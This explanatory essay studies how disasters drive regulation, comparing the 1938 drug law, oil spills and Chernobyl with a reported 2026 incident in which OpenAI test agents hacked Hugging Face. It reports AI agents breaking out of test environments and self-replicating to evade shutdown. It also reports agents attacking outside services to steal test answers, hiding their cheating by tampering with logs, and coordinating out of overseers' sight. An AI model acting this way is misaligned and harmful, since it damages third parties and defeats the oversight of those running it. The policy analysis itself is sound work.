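Suppose a company publishes an AI model that anyone can download. A stranger retrains it to ignore its safety rules, and a small firm abroad uses that version to run an agent that trades online. The agent copies itself to rented servers, pays for them out of its earnings and keeps running after the firm shuts down the original. At least four parties could get the blame, and each would have a defence.

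| Party | Reason to blame it | Likely defence | Law this would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Released a capable model with weak safeguards | Somebody else removed the safeguards | Testing before release, liability for harm |
| Modifier | Removed the safeguards | Did not run the agent, and may be anonymous | Criminal penalties, limits on publishing models |
| Operator | Started the agent and did not supervise it | Shut it down as soon as the problem appeared | Duties to monitor agents and report escapes |
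| Host | Rented computers to the agent | Had a paying customer and no reason for suspicion | Identity checks, a duty to cut agents off |

This is the kind of complex cause that Stone thought politically weak. All four could tell a partly true story in which somebody else was responsible, and the developer might prefer to call it an accident. Stone listed "machines that run amok" as an accidental cause, along with the weather. The Hugging Face incident was simpler, because OpenAI had both built the model and run the agents.

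A rule that assigns responsibility beforehand would settle some disputes over blame. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to developers and deployers, but people who modify models are harder to cover. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

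Legislators can also regulate whoever can stop the harm, whether or not they caused it. The Take It Down Act does this by making platforms remove images that other people created. Abraham and colleagues recommend regulating decentralised AI in a similar way, through cloud companies, model providers and hosting platforms. An agent has to run on somebody's computer, so the host may be the easiest party to regulate even when it is the least to blame. If the agent broke into the computer instead of renting it, the host is also a victim, and a new duty to police its own machines may look unfair.

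An agent that keeps itself running should score high on Slovic's dimensions. It is new, most people can't observe it, experts disagree about what it might do next, and its owner has lost control of it. It could therefore alarm people without doing much damage, as Three Mile Island did. But if officials describe it as another form of malware, people will compare it with the computer worms that have spread since 1988, and the signal will be much weaker.

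A first outbreak might also look like the fault of one careless firm. A second, with a different model and a different operator, would make that explanation less believable, just as the Ethiopian crash made it harder to blame Lion Air for the earlier one. But people would have to know that the two outbreaks had a common cause. In March 2019 regulators had satellite tracks, wreckage and an established system of crash investigation, and the FAA still took three days to act. AI has no comparable investigators, and an agent that has spread across rented servers may leave few records that anyone is obliged to hand over. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a few engineers could recognise the pattern after a second outbreak without anyone else hearing about it.

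## How much depends on proposals that were ready beforehand?

Blame and novelty may persuade people that something has to change, but lawmakers still need a bill to vote on. If nobody drafted one before the incident, it has to be written while the public is losing interest.

### Writing a law takes longer than attention lasts

A bill has to fit into existing law, so specialists usually draft it. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office then estimates the cost of almost every bill that a committee approves. The sponsors also have to find out who objects to each clause and what would win them over, which tends to take the longest.

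The history of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives some idea of the time involved. In March 1933 Rexford Tugwell, a senior official in the Department of Agriculture, formed a small group to draft a replacement for the 1906 law on food and medicines. The law professor David Cavers, a member of the group, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939) that the group worked from late March until Senator Royal Copeland introduced its bill on 12 June. Copeland later admitted that he had not read the whole bill.

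Eleven weeks was fast, and it was possible only because the FDA already knew from experience what was wrong with the old law. If attention halves every four weeks, as in the earlier example of a bill that needs a year, a group that started on the day of an incident and worked at the same pace would finish its first draft about two weeks before the window closed.

Working quickly also made drug and food companies suspicious, because the group met them in late April 1933 without a draft to show them. Cavers thought the bill would have progressed faster if the group had taken longer and let everyone read the text first.

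### Softening up

Kingdon used the phrase "softening up" for the years advocates spend getting people used to an idea before it has any chance of becoming law. They publish reports, give speeches, testify at hearings and introduce bills they expect to fail. Politicians and the public often have to hear a proposal several times before it stops sounding extreme. Sponsors also learn from a failed bill who will fight them and on which points. Kingdon also noticed that successful proposals were mostly new combinations of familiar ideas.

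Advocates spent five years building support for the food and drug bill. A law barred the FDA from spending public money to influence Congress, so the agency put together an exhibition of products that it could not stop under the 1906 law. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of its own history, these included Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, and Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that permanently blinded at least one woman. A reporter who went with Eleanor Roosevelt to see the exhibition called it the "American Chamber of Horrors". FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) recounts that an FDA employee used the name for a book that helped win over women's groups.

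Meanwhile, Copeland made concessions. Magazine publishers hated a clause that let the government grade the quality of food, since shoppers who trusted the grades might notice advertised brands less. He dropped the clause in 1934, and much of the publishers' opposition ended. But the concessions weakened the bill. The campaign group Consumers Research condemned the new text, and many liberals gave up on the bill.

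The Senate passed a version of the bill in 1935. The House passed its own in 1936, by 151 votes to 27, but the two chambers could not agree whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House did not act on it.

### The sulfanilamide poisonings

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). It did not test whether the mixture was poisonous, and the law did not require it to.

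Patients were ill for one to three weeks and died in severe pain as their kidneys failed. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the toll at 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field staff to track down the medicine and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Its only legal ground was the label. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not, so Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution".

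Copeland's bill would probably not have prevented the deaths, because it would have let the FDA seize the medicine as dangerous only once it was on sale. The 1933 group knew that a licensing system would protect people better, but it was working within the FDA's existing policing role, and Cavers doubted that Congress would have accepted anything more ambitious.

The deaths changed that. Before the end of 1937 Copeland introduced a short separate bill that barred companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it safe. Representative Virgil Chapman wrote a fuller version, and a House committee added it to the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The rule on new drugs took effect that day, and most of the others a year later.

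### Did the deaths cause the law?

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, examine the 1938 Act as a case of what they call the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with regulation. They note that scholars apply this narrative to cases from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* to the gas leak at Bhopal.

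The FDA's own history credits the public outcry over the elixir with propelling the 1938 bill through Congress. But Cavers thought there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. Companies also expected one and concentrated on weakening it. Cavers had helped to write the bill and called himself a biased judge, but the dates mostly support his view. Both chambers had passed a version before anyone took the elixir, and the rules on food and cosmetics were unrelated to it.

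Opposition to the bill also continued after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress left control of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which the bill's supporters had opposed for years. Apple growers, who worried about limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on their fruit, then got a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 law. The House passed the bill with the clause anyway, and negotiators from both chambers later softened it.

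There was also little sign of a sustained public outcry over the bill. Cavers found that the *New York Times* had put it on the front page once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

Daniel Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power* offers a different explanation, summarised in Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, a review by a former FDA employee. The FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time, and it and its allies in Congress shaped how people understood the deaths. News coverage was limited at first because most of the victims were Black men, whom journalists largely ignored. Sympathy grew after an official report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Carpenter makes a similar argument about thalidomide. The 1962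 *Washington Post* story that made Frances Kelsey famous came from a leak that Senator Kefauver's subcommittee timed to help his stalled drug bill.

If Carpenter is right, advocates need to have a draft ready and also be ready to tell the public what an event means. But the FDA could not have told this story without the deaths, so in his account they are a smaller part of the explanation but still a necessary one.

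Two other poisonings help to separate the effect of having a bill ready from the effect of the tragedy itself. In 1930 a contaminated ginger extract, which people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of Americans. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, public policy did not change, although an association of victims claimed 30,000 members. Congress had no reform bill before it at the time, which fits the idea that having one ready matters. But many people, including some of the victims, blamed only the drinkers, and that alone may explain why policy did not change.

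A ready proposal was not enough when dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, caused deaths and blindness in the mid-1930s. Copeland's bill was before Congress at the time, but it still did not pass. The dinitrophenol injuries came a few at a time, whereas Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people within two months.

The poisonings most likely produced the Act's rule on new drugs and sped up the rest. Some version of the Act would probably have passed without them, perhaps later and without the new-drug rule that people now remember it for.

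### Two oil disasters

When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on 24 March 1989, the House bill that became the Oil Pollution Act was eight days old, the latest of many such bills. In 1986 Congress had created a fund for cleaning up oil spills, but it had never authorised anyone to raise or spend the money. The main obstacle was that the House had wanted federal law to override the stricter liability laws of some coastal states, and the Senate had refused.

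After the spill the House gave way. In August 1990 it passed the final bill 360 to 0, and the Senate passed it 99 to 0. The Act raised the limits on what polluters had to pay, opened the fund, and required double hulls on new tankers and response plans for spills. It became law almost 17 months after the spill. More accidents helped keep the bill moving, including three American tanker and barge spills within about two days in June 1989.

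On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well leaked for about 84 days and released more than 200 million gallons of oil, the largest spill in US waters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

| | *Exxon Valdez* | *Deepwater Horizon* |
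|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the accident | None | 11 |
| Oil spilled | About 11 million gallons | More than 200 million gallons |
| House bill already introduced | Eight days earlier | Seven months earlier |
| Control of Congress | Democrats | Democrats |
| President | Republican | Democrat |
| Main dispute | State liability laws | $75 million limit on liability |
| Outcome in Congress | Oil Pollution Act | No comparable safety law |

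Legal Planet's *Legislative response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2010) reports that by early July 2010 Congress had passed a law letting the Coast Guard draw up to $100 million from the spill fund. The House had also voted to let the families of the dead claim more compensation. At the end of July the House passed a broad bill on offshore drilling, largely along party lines. According to Winston & Strawn's *Justice Department Deepwater Horizon Lawsuit May Spur Congressional Action*, the Senate version stalled because Republicans and some Democrats from oil states objected to abolishing the $75 million limit on the economic damages a company had to pay. Two years later Congress passed a law that sent most of the pollution fines to the Gulf states but did little to prevent another blowout.

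The Interior Department did much more without Congress. It stopped deepwater drilling from May to October 2010. It broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had collected money from oil companies while regulating their safety, and gave those jobs to separate bodies. In October it required every offshore operator to run a formal safety management programme. The department had proposed a smaller version of this rule in June 2009, ten months before the explosion, so a ready proposal did succeed in this case, where it didn't need 60 votes in the Senate.

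Interior's changes were at the stronger end of the range described in *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book that compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The range runs from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to reorganised agencies and tighter standards. However, rules that an agency makes alone are easier to undo. Interior issued stricter well-control rules in 2016, and a new administration loosened them in 2019.

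### Why did Congress act in 1990 and not in 2010?

Having a proposal ready explains less than one might expect. The drilling bill that the House passed in 2010 dated from September 2009, but it began as a bill about leasing and royalties, and the House added much of the safety material after the explosion. On safety, the 1990 bill was better prepared. But raising the liability limit needed hardly any drafting, since it meant changing one number in an existing law. Senators tried to do that within weeks by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, one sponsor pointed out that BP had already promised to pay all legitimate claims and asked why the Senate should hesitate to hold it to that. The measure failed because Republican senators objected, even though its text was complete.

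Party control alone doesn't explain the difference either. Congress passed the 1990 Act unanimously under divided government, while the Democrats failed in 2010 despite holding the presidency and both chambers. They lacked the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate and could not count on all of their own members. The parties had also become less willing to cooperate. Senate Republicans told The New York Times that they opposed this bill, not oil-spill legislation in general, and they offered their own. The Progressive Policy Institute adds that urgency faded during the election season. Republicans won the House in November, and Congress did not act when a presidential commission recommended a higher limit in January 2011.

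The industry's position is the explanation that best fits the two outcomes. Smaller drilling companies argued that unlimited liability would put them out of business and leave the Gulf to the largest companies (The Washington Times, 2010). ProPublica's *A Year After Gulf Tragedy, Offshore Oil Companies Still Shielded* blames the legislation's failure on lobbying by the oil industry, the US Chamber of Commerce and cruise lines. The cruise lines became opponents because reformers had widened the bill to change the law on deaths at sea. The people harmed by the spill also lived in places that depended on drilling for jobs, and some of their senators defended the limit on liability.

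In 1989 the oil companies were on the defensive, and a federal law would help them by creating a shared fund for large spills at a time when several states were writing stricter laws of their own. The companies disliked much of the final Act, but they had less reason to prefer no federal law.

Another difference has little to do with politics. By 2010 the Oil Pollution Act already made BP responsible for the clean-up, and BP waived the limit on damages and promised $20 billion for claims. BP's response, like Uber's decision to stop its tests after Elaine Herzberg's death, may have made a new law seem less urgent. Two cases can't show which of these causes mattered most, but they show that a bigger disaster and an available bill are not enough to produce a new law.

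### Chernobyl and an agency that was ready

Governments can prepare an institution beforehand, as well as the text of a proposal. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish nuclear workers detected the radiation two days later. No treaty obliged it to warn its neighbours. Five months after the explosion, countries adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them.

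They did this through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union belonged to and which employed both nuclear specialists and treaty lawyers. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compared several disasters to see whether an AI warning shot might lead to treaties. It doubts that any other body could have done this so quickly during the Cold War. The agency had also published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the experts who met in Vienna that summer could build on them and finished in less than four weeks.

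The conventions were fairly easy for governments to accept because they covered what to do after an accident and did not require anyone to build a safer reactor. Governments did not agree on a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the same agency, with 25 more years of experience, produced only a non-binding action plan.

The Option Space's account of the ozone layer also suggests that industry matters as much as preparation. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in fridges and spray cans could destroy ozone, and manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. By the time of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, the chemical company DuPont had substitutes it could sell and supported regulation. The Option Space chose well-known cases and calls its conclusions a rough map. It found no AI body with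 a comparable mix of technical expertise and diplomatic standing.

### Is readiness only visible in hindsight?

Members of Congress now introduce more than 10,000 bills in each two-year term, and only a few per cent become law. After almost any disaster, somebody can therefore find an earlier bill on the subject. People tend to remember that bill only if it passed, the same selection problem that affects lists of accidents and laws. The background-check proposal that failed after the Sandy Hook shooting rested on ideas that advocates had been refining for years. In the states, too, having gun bills available after a mass shooting has rarely been enough to overcome a hostile majority.

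"Ready" is also hard to define. In 1937 a complete bill existed, but it did not include the rule on new drugs. In 2010 a bill on offshore drilling existed, but it mostly covered other aspects of drilling. Someone who knows the outcome could classify either case as ready or not ready. A fairer test would fix the definition in advance, for example as a full text with sponsors in both chambers, a cost estimate and at least one hearing. Researchers could then compare how often such proposals passed with and without an accident, which nobody appears to have done.

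Even without such a count, *Deepwater Horizon* and the gun bills show that a ready proposal is not sufficient. It does not seem strictly necessary either. Congress wrote much of its 2020 law on aircraft certification after the two 737 MAX crashes, using investigators' findings, while the grounding kept the problem on the agenda. Copeland drafted his rule on new drugs within weeks, although he already had a bill to attach it to.

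A ready proposal can therefore help a great deal, depending on the opposition. It saves months of drafting and bargaining, which matters most when nothing else will hold public attention for that long. It helps much less when a well-organised industry or a Senate minority would rather have no law, because either can block a finished bill as easily as a rough one. The years spent building support for a proposal may matter more than the text they produce. Copeland used those years to win over the publishers with concessions, one clause at a time, which nobody could have done in the eight months after the poisonings.

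## What changed after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. A review by METR, a research institute, found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and they also got into four other online services. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries.

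By early December the incident had led to official letters, a state subpoena, a Senate inquiry and a hearing. The bill most closely associated with it was still in a House committee. The White House had obtained safety promises from AI companies, but the promises were not legally binding.

### From the disclosure to the December deadlines

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, in a blog post on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026). It had detected the attack itself and reported it to the FBI. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

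On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running such tests until it could show that it could control them. They added that OpenAI might already have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The same day, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Altman for a briefing. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

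Two senators wrote to Altman on 9 September. Richard Blumenthal objected that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with each other (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

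Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that much of the debate was about who should pay. Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Liu that existing laws might cover the incident but would produce a lot of confusing case law. He urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when an agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would let China get ahead.

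The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case meritless. The same day, President Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. A few days later, Trump set up an AI task force with 120 days to report. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), one of its aims was to avoid too much regulation.

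| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal |
| 3 August | Attorneys general and House members wrote to OpenAI | Attention |
| 24 August | Alabama issued a subpoena | Attention |
| 9 September | Hawley opened an inquiry | Attention |
| 29 September | Companies signed the White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
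| 30 September | Senate subcommittee held a hearing | Attention |
| Early October | Trump set up a task force | Attention |
| 3 December | Companies agreed deadlines under the accord | Voluntary commitment |

Nothing in the table is a binding policy change. Alabama's subpoena does place a legal duty on OpenAI, and a court order in the California case would too, but both rely on existing laws. According to a report in MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America, the attacks exposed gaps in the states' AI laws, so regulators had to fall back on consumer-protection law and lawsuits.

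The incident could still lead to a law. Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments within three months of the newspaper story about Frances Kelsey, but the Oil Pollution Act came almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In September, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought AI safety legislation before the November election might be a remote possibility.

### A bill older than the incident

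Lieu had drafted his bill before the public heard of the attack. Every page of a draft on his website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's blog post. In late June, Moran had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The incident didn't produce the Kill Switch Act, but it gave the sponsors a better argument for it and may have affected when they introduced it.

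The bill applies to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop or shut down their systems. The companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

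After such an incident, the department could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down its system. It would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

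- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two seem to fit the Hugging Face incident well. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the hearing that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs. But the bill counts these events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this exclusion and adds that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, whereas the test used a model OpenAI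 had not released.

A regulator could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The bill may not cover the incident that its sponsors now cite to support it. This is a risk whenever people use an event to promote a proposal written before it happened. A short amendment could fix the problem here.

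The 15-day reports would give officials an indicator that could outlast public attention. The public would learn less from them, because the bill exempts non-public information in the reports from freedom-of-information laws.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House in the new Congress.

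One obstacle is a disagreement over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a competing bipartisan bill, would in its original form stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal law could set a minimum standard but opposes a maximum. In November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed letting states keep stricter laws, though she had not yet published new text. In the 1980s a similar argument over state liability laws held up oil-spill legislation until the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

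### What the companies promised

On 3 December members of the AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying out the accord. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

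The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That nearly describes what happened at Hugging Face, which suggests the incident influenced at least how the companies are carrying out the accord. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. The government can't fine a company under the accord for missing a deadline.

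OpenAI had also acted on its own, saying it would isolate its test environments better, restrict their internet access and add other safeguards. Axios reports that the incident led the company to slow the release of one of its models. If the auditors find real problems and the companies correct them, these measures could improve safety more than a weak law would. They could also make a law seem less necessary, as Uber's decision to stop testing may have done after Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018.

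### Why did earlier incidents get less of a response?

Before the Hugging Face hack, AI models had helped people break into computer systems, sometimes with much worse consequences. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from the newsletter Digital Spirits, lists several incidents from the previous nine months and asks why officials largely ignored them.

| Incident | Who made it public | Who was directing the AI | What happened |
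|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Anthropic | A Chinese state hacking group | Claude did 80–90% of the work in several successful operations |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Small cybersecurity firms | One or more unidentified attackers | Theft of hundreds of millions of records from nine agencies |
| Claude Mythos Preview, reported April 2026 | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | Testers, who told it to try to escape | The model left its test environment and then, without being asked, posted on public web pages |
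| JadePuffer, reported 1 July 2026 | The cybersecurity firm Sysdig | Unidentified criminals | Ransomware attack that AI carried out from start to finish |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nobody told the agents to attack the company | About 700 agents attacked the company |

The Mexican case did the most harm of the five. The stolen records included taxpayers' finances and the details of domestic violence victims. The same campaign also reached a water utility, where Claude identified the industrial control systems as a target without being asked. The attackers failed to get into them because the utility had changed its default passwords, as Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told senators at the September hearing. If harm decided how governments respond, this incident should have had the strongest response.

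Digital Spirits suggests that it mattered who reported the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have the authority to make people listen, and this time they said clearly that the incidents were important. Earlier, Anthropic had mentioned the Mythos escape only in a long technical document, and had let less well-known firms describe the Mexican attacks. Few people outside cybersecurity heard about JadePuffer.

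OpenAI's statements do fit this explanation. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that the incident was "unprecedented" and "an important moment for AI safety". A month later the company called it a "warning shot" for the world. Companies facing blame more often play down an incident, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

GTG-1002 is the main difficulty for this explanation, because it suggests that a well-known company can get an incident into the news without keeping it there. Anthropic itself announced the campaign prominently, and the announcement got front-page coverage. But Congress held only one hearing in response, which also covered quantum and cloud computing, and most people had moved on by the new year.

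The two cases differ more clearly in who was to blame. In November 2025 the obvious culprit was a foreign government, so people could see the campaign as a spying problem rather than a reason to regulate American AI companies. In July 2026 an American company had built the models, started the test and failed to notice that its agents had escaped. The attorneys general could tell that company what to do. But OpenAI gave the public an authoritative account and a culprit in the same announcement, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

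Evidence on persuasion also suggests that the event mattered at least as much as the speaker. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that tested arguments for AI safety rules. The July script cited warnings about catastrophic risks from Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, and both liberals and conservatives then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Other parts of the script also changed, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. The focus groups also tested only whether people believe a story once they hear it, not how an incident gets into the news.

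Some of the difference may be due to how serious the hack was. Digital Spirits notes that OpenAI's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw, while the models in Anthropic's later cases apparently did not. The comparison can't rule out any of these explanations, because it covers only five incidents, all chosen by a writer who already thought officials had missed earlier warnings.

### Did the public notice?

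Americans strongly supported AI regulation before they could have known about the attack. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults dated 13 July, 89 per cent favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

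These were different questions, so the three-point difference means nothing. But when nearly nine in ten people already agree, an incident can add few supporters. Support also varies with the wording of the question. A June AI Policy Institute poll, reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found 68 per cent support for a formal government review of advanced models before release.

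Polls about AI in general also show little sign of a sudden change. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so the increase could be chance. Both of these polls also took place after OpenAI's disclosure, so they can't show how opinion changed from before it.

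Attitudes to AI may have been getting worse anyway. According to Semafor, polling by Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. That comparison covers too long a period to show the effect of one incident.

Many people may not have heard of the incident in its first month. Most participants in the Engagious focus groups did not know about it beforehand, and many were horrified to learn of it. Focus groups are small and don't represent the country, but these are a reason not to assume that the public follows the same news as people in politics. By contrast, 69 per cent of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but the companies' appeals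 may have reached more of the public than news of the hack did.

Even after the incident, when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, more were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about agents doing harm by themselves (33 per cent).

Public opinion is unlikely to explain why officials became so active after July, because the polls suggest that most voters already wanted stricter rules. But officials now had a specific company to question about a specific failure.

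### Did later disclosures renew attention or dull it?

The Senate hearing took place ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If attention had halved every four weeks, as in the earlier hypothetical example, only about a sixth would have remained by then. New information about the incident seems to have prevented such a steady decline.

People at first believed that one or two agents were involved. On 26 August, METR and OpenAI published reports showing that the attack was much larger. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The incident returned to national television, including a public television report carried by PBA. In September, six research groups said that the agents had used at least ten other websites that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private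 Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months.

The inquiries came soon after these findings. Blumenthal wrote of new evidence that the agents' activity was more extensive than OpenAI had admitted. Hawley said "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. A slow investigation can therefore help keep an incident on the agenda, especially if each report shows that the previous account was incomplete. The long grounding of the 737 MAX had a similar effect.

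Other organisations also disclosed incidents. Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and hacked outside organisations. Meta reported a case on 6 August. In October the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model it was testing had submitted malicious code to a real software project.

These cases made it harder to blame the problem on carelessness at one company. Lieu cited both OpenAI and Anthropic in an opinion piece that his office published in support of his bill, and Hawley asked about "other incidents of AI models going rogue". Kingdon had noticed the same effect with air crashes. The later disclosures may also have brought attention back to the original incident. On 30 September, the Associated Press published a timeline, carried by ABC News, of AI safety events "since the attack on Hugging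 Face", and updated it in October.

Some signs suggested that such reports were becoming routine. The September version described other companies as having "jumped on the bandwagon" with their own concerning events. In October, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) described "one alarming announcement after another". Officials also focused mostly on OpenAI. Overall, the evidence suggests that the later cases renewed concern during the first three months, but people could still lose interest after a long series of similar reports without serious harm.

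### What else was pushing in the same direction?

Several of these developments had started before July. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June asking AI developers to cooperate voluntarily with the government before releasing their most powerful models. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend access for all users because it could not check their nationality. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors had released in June.

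State attorneys general were also looking into OpenAI before the incident. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported on 13 June that a coalition of them was investigating the company on a wide range of topics. The August letter dealt specifically with Hugging Face, but the states may have responded faster because they were already watching OpenAI.

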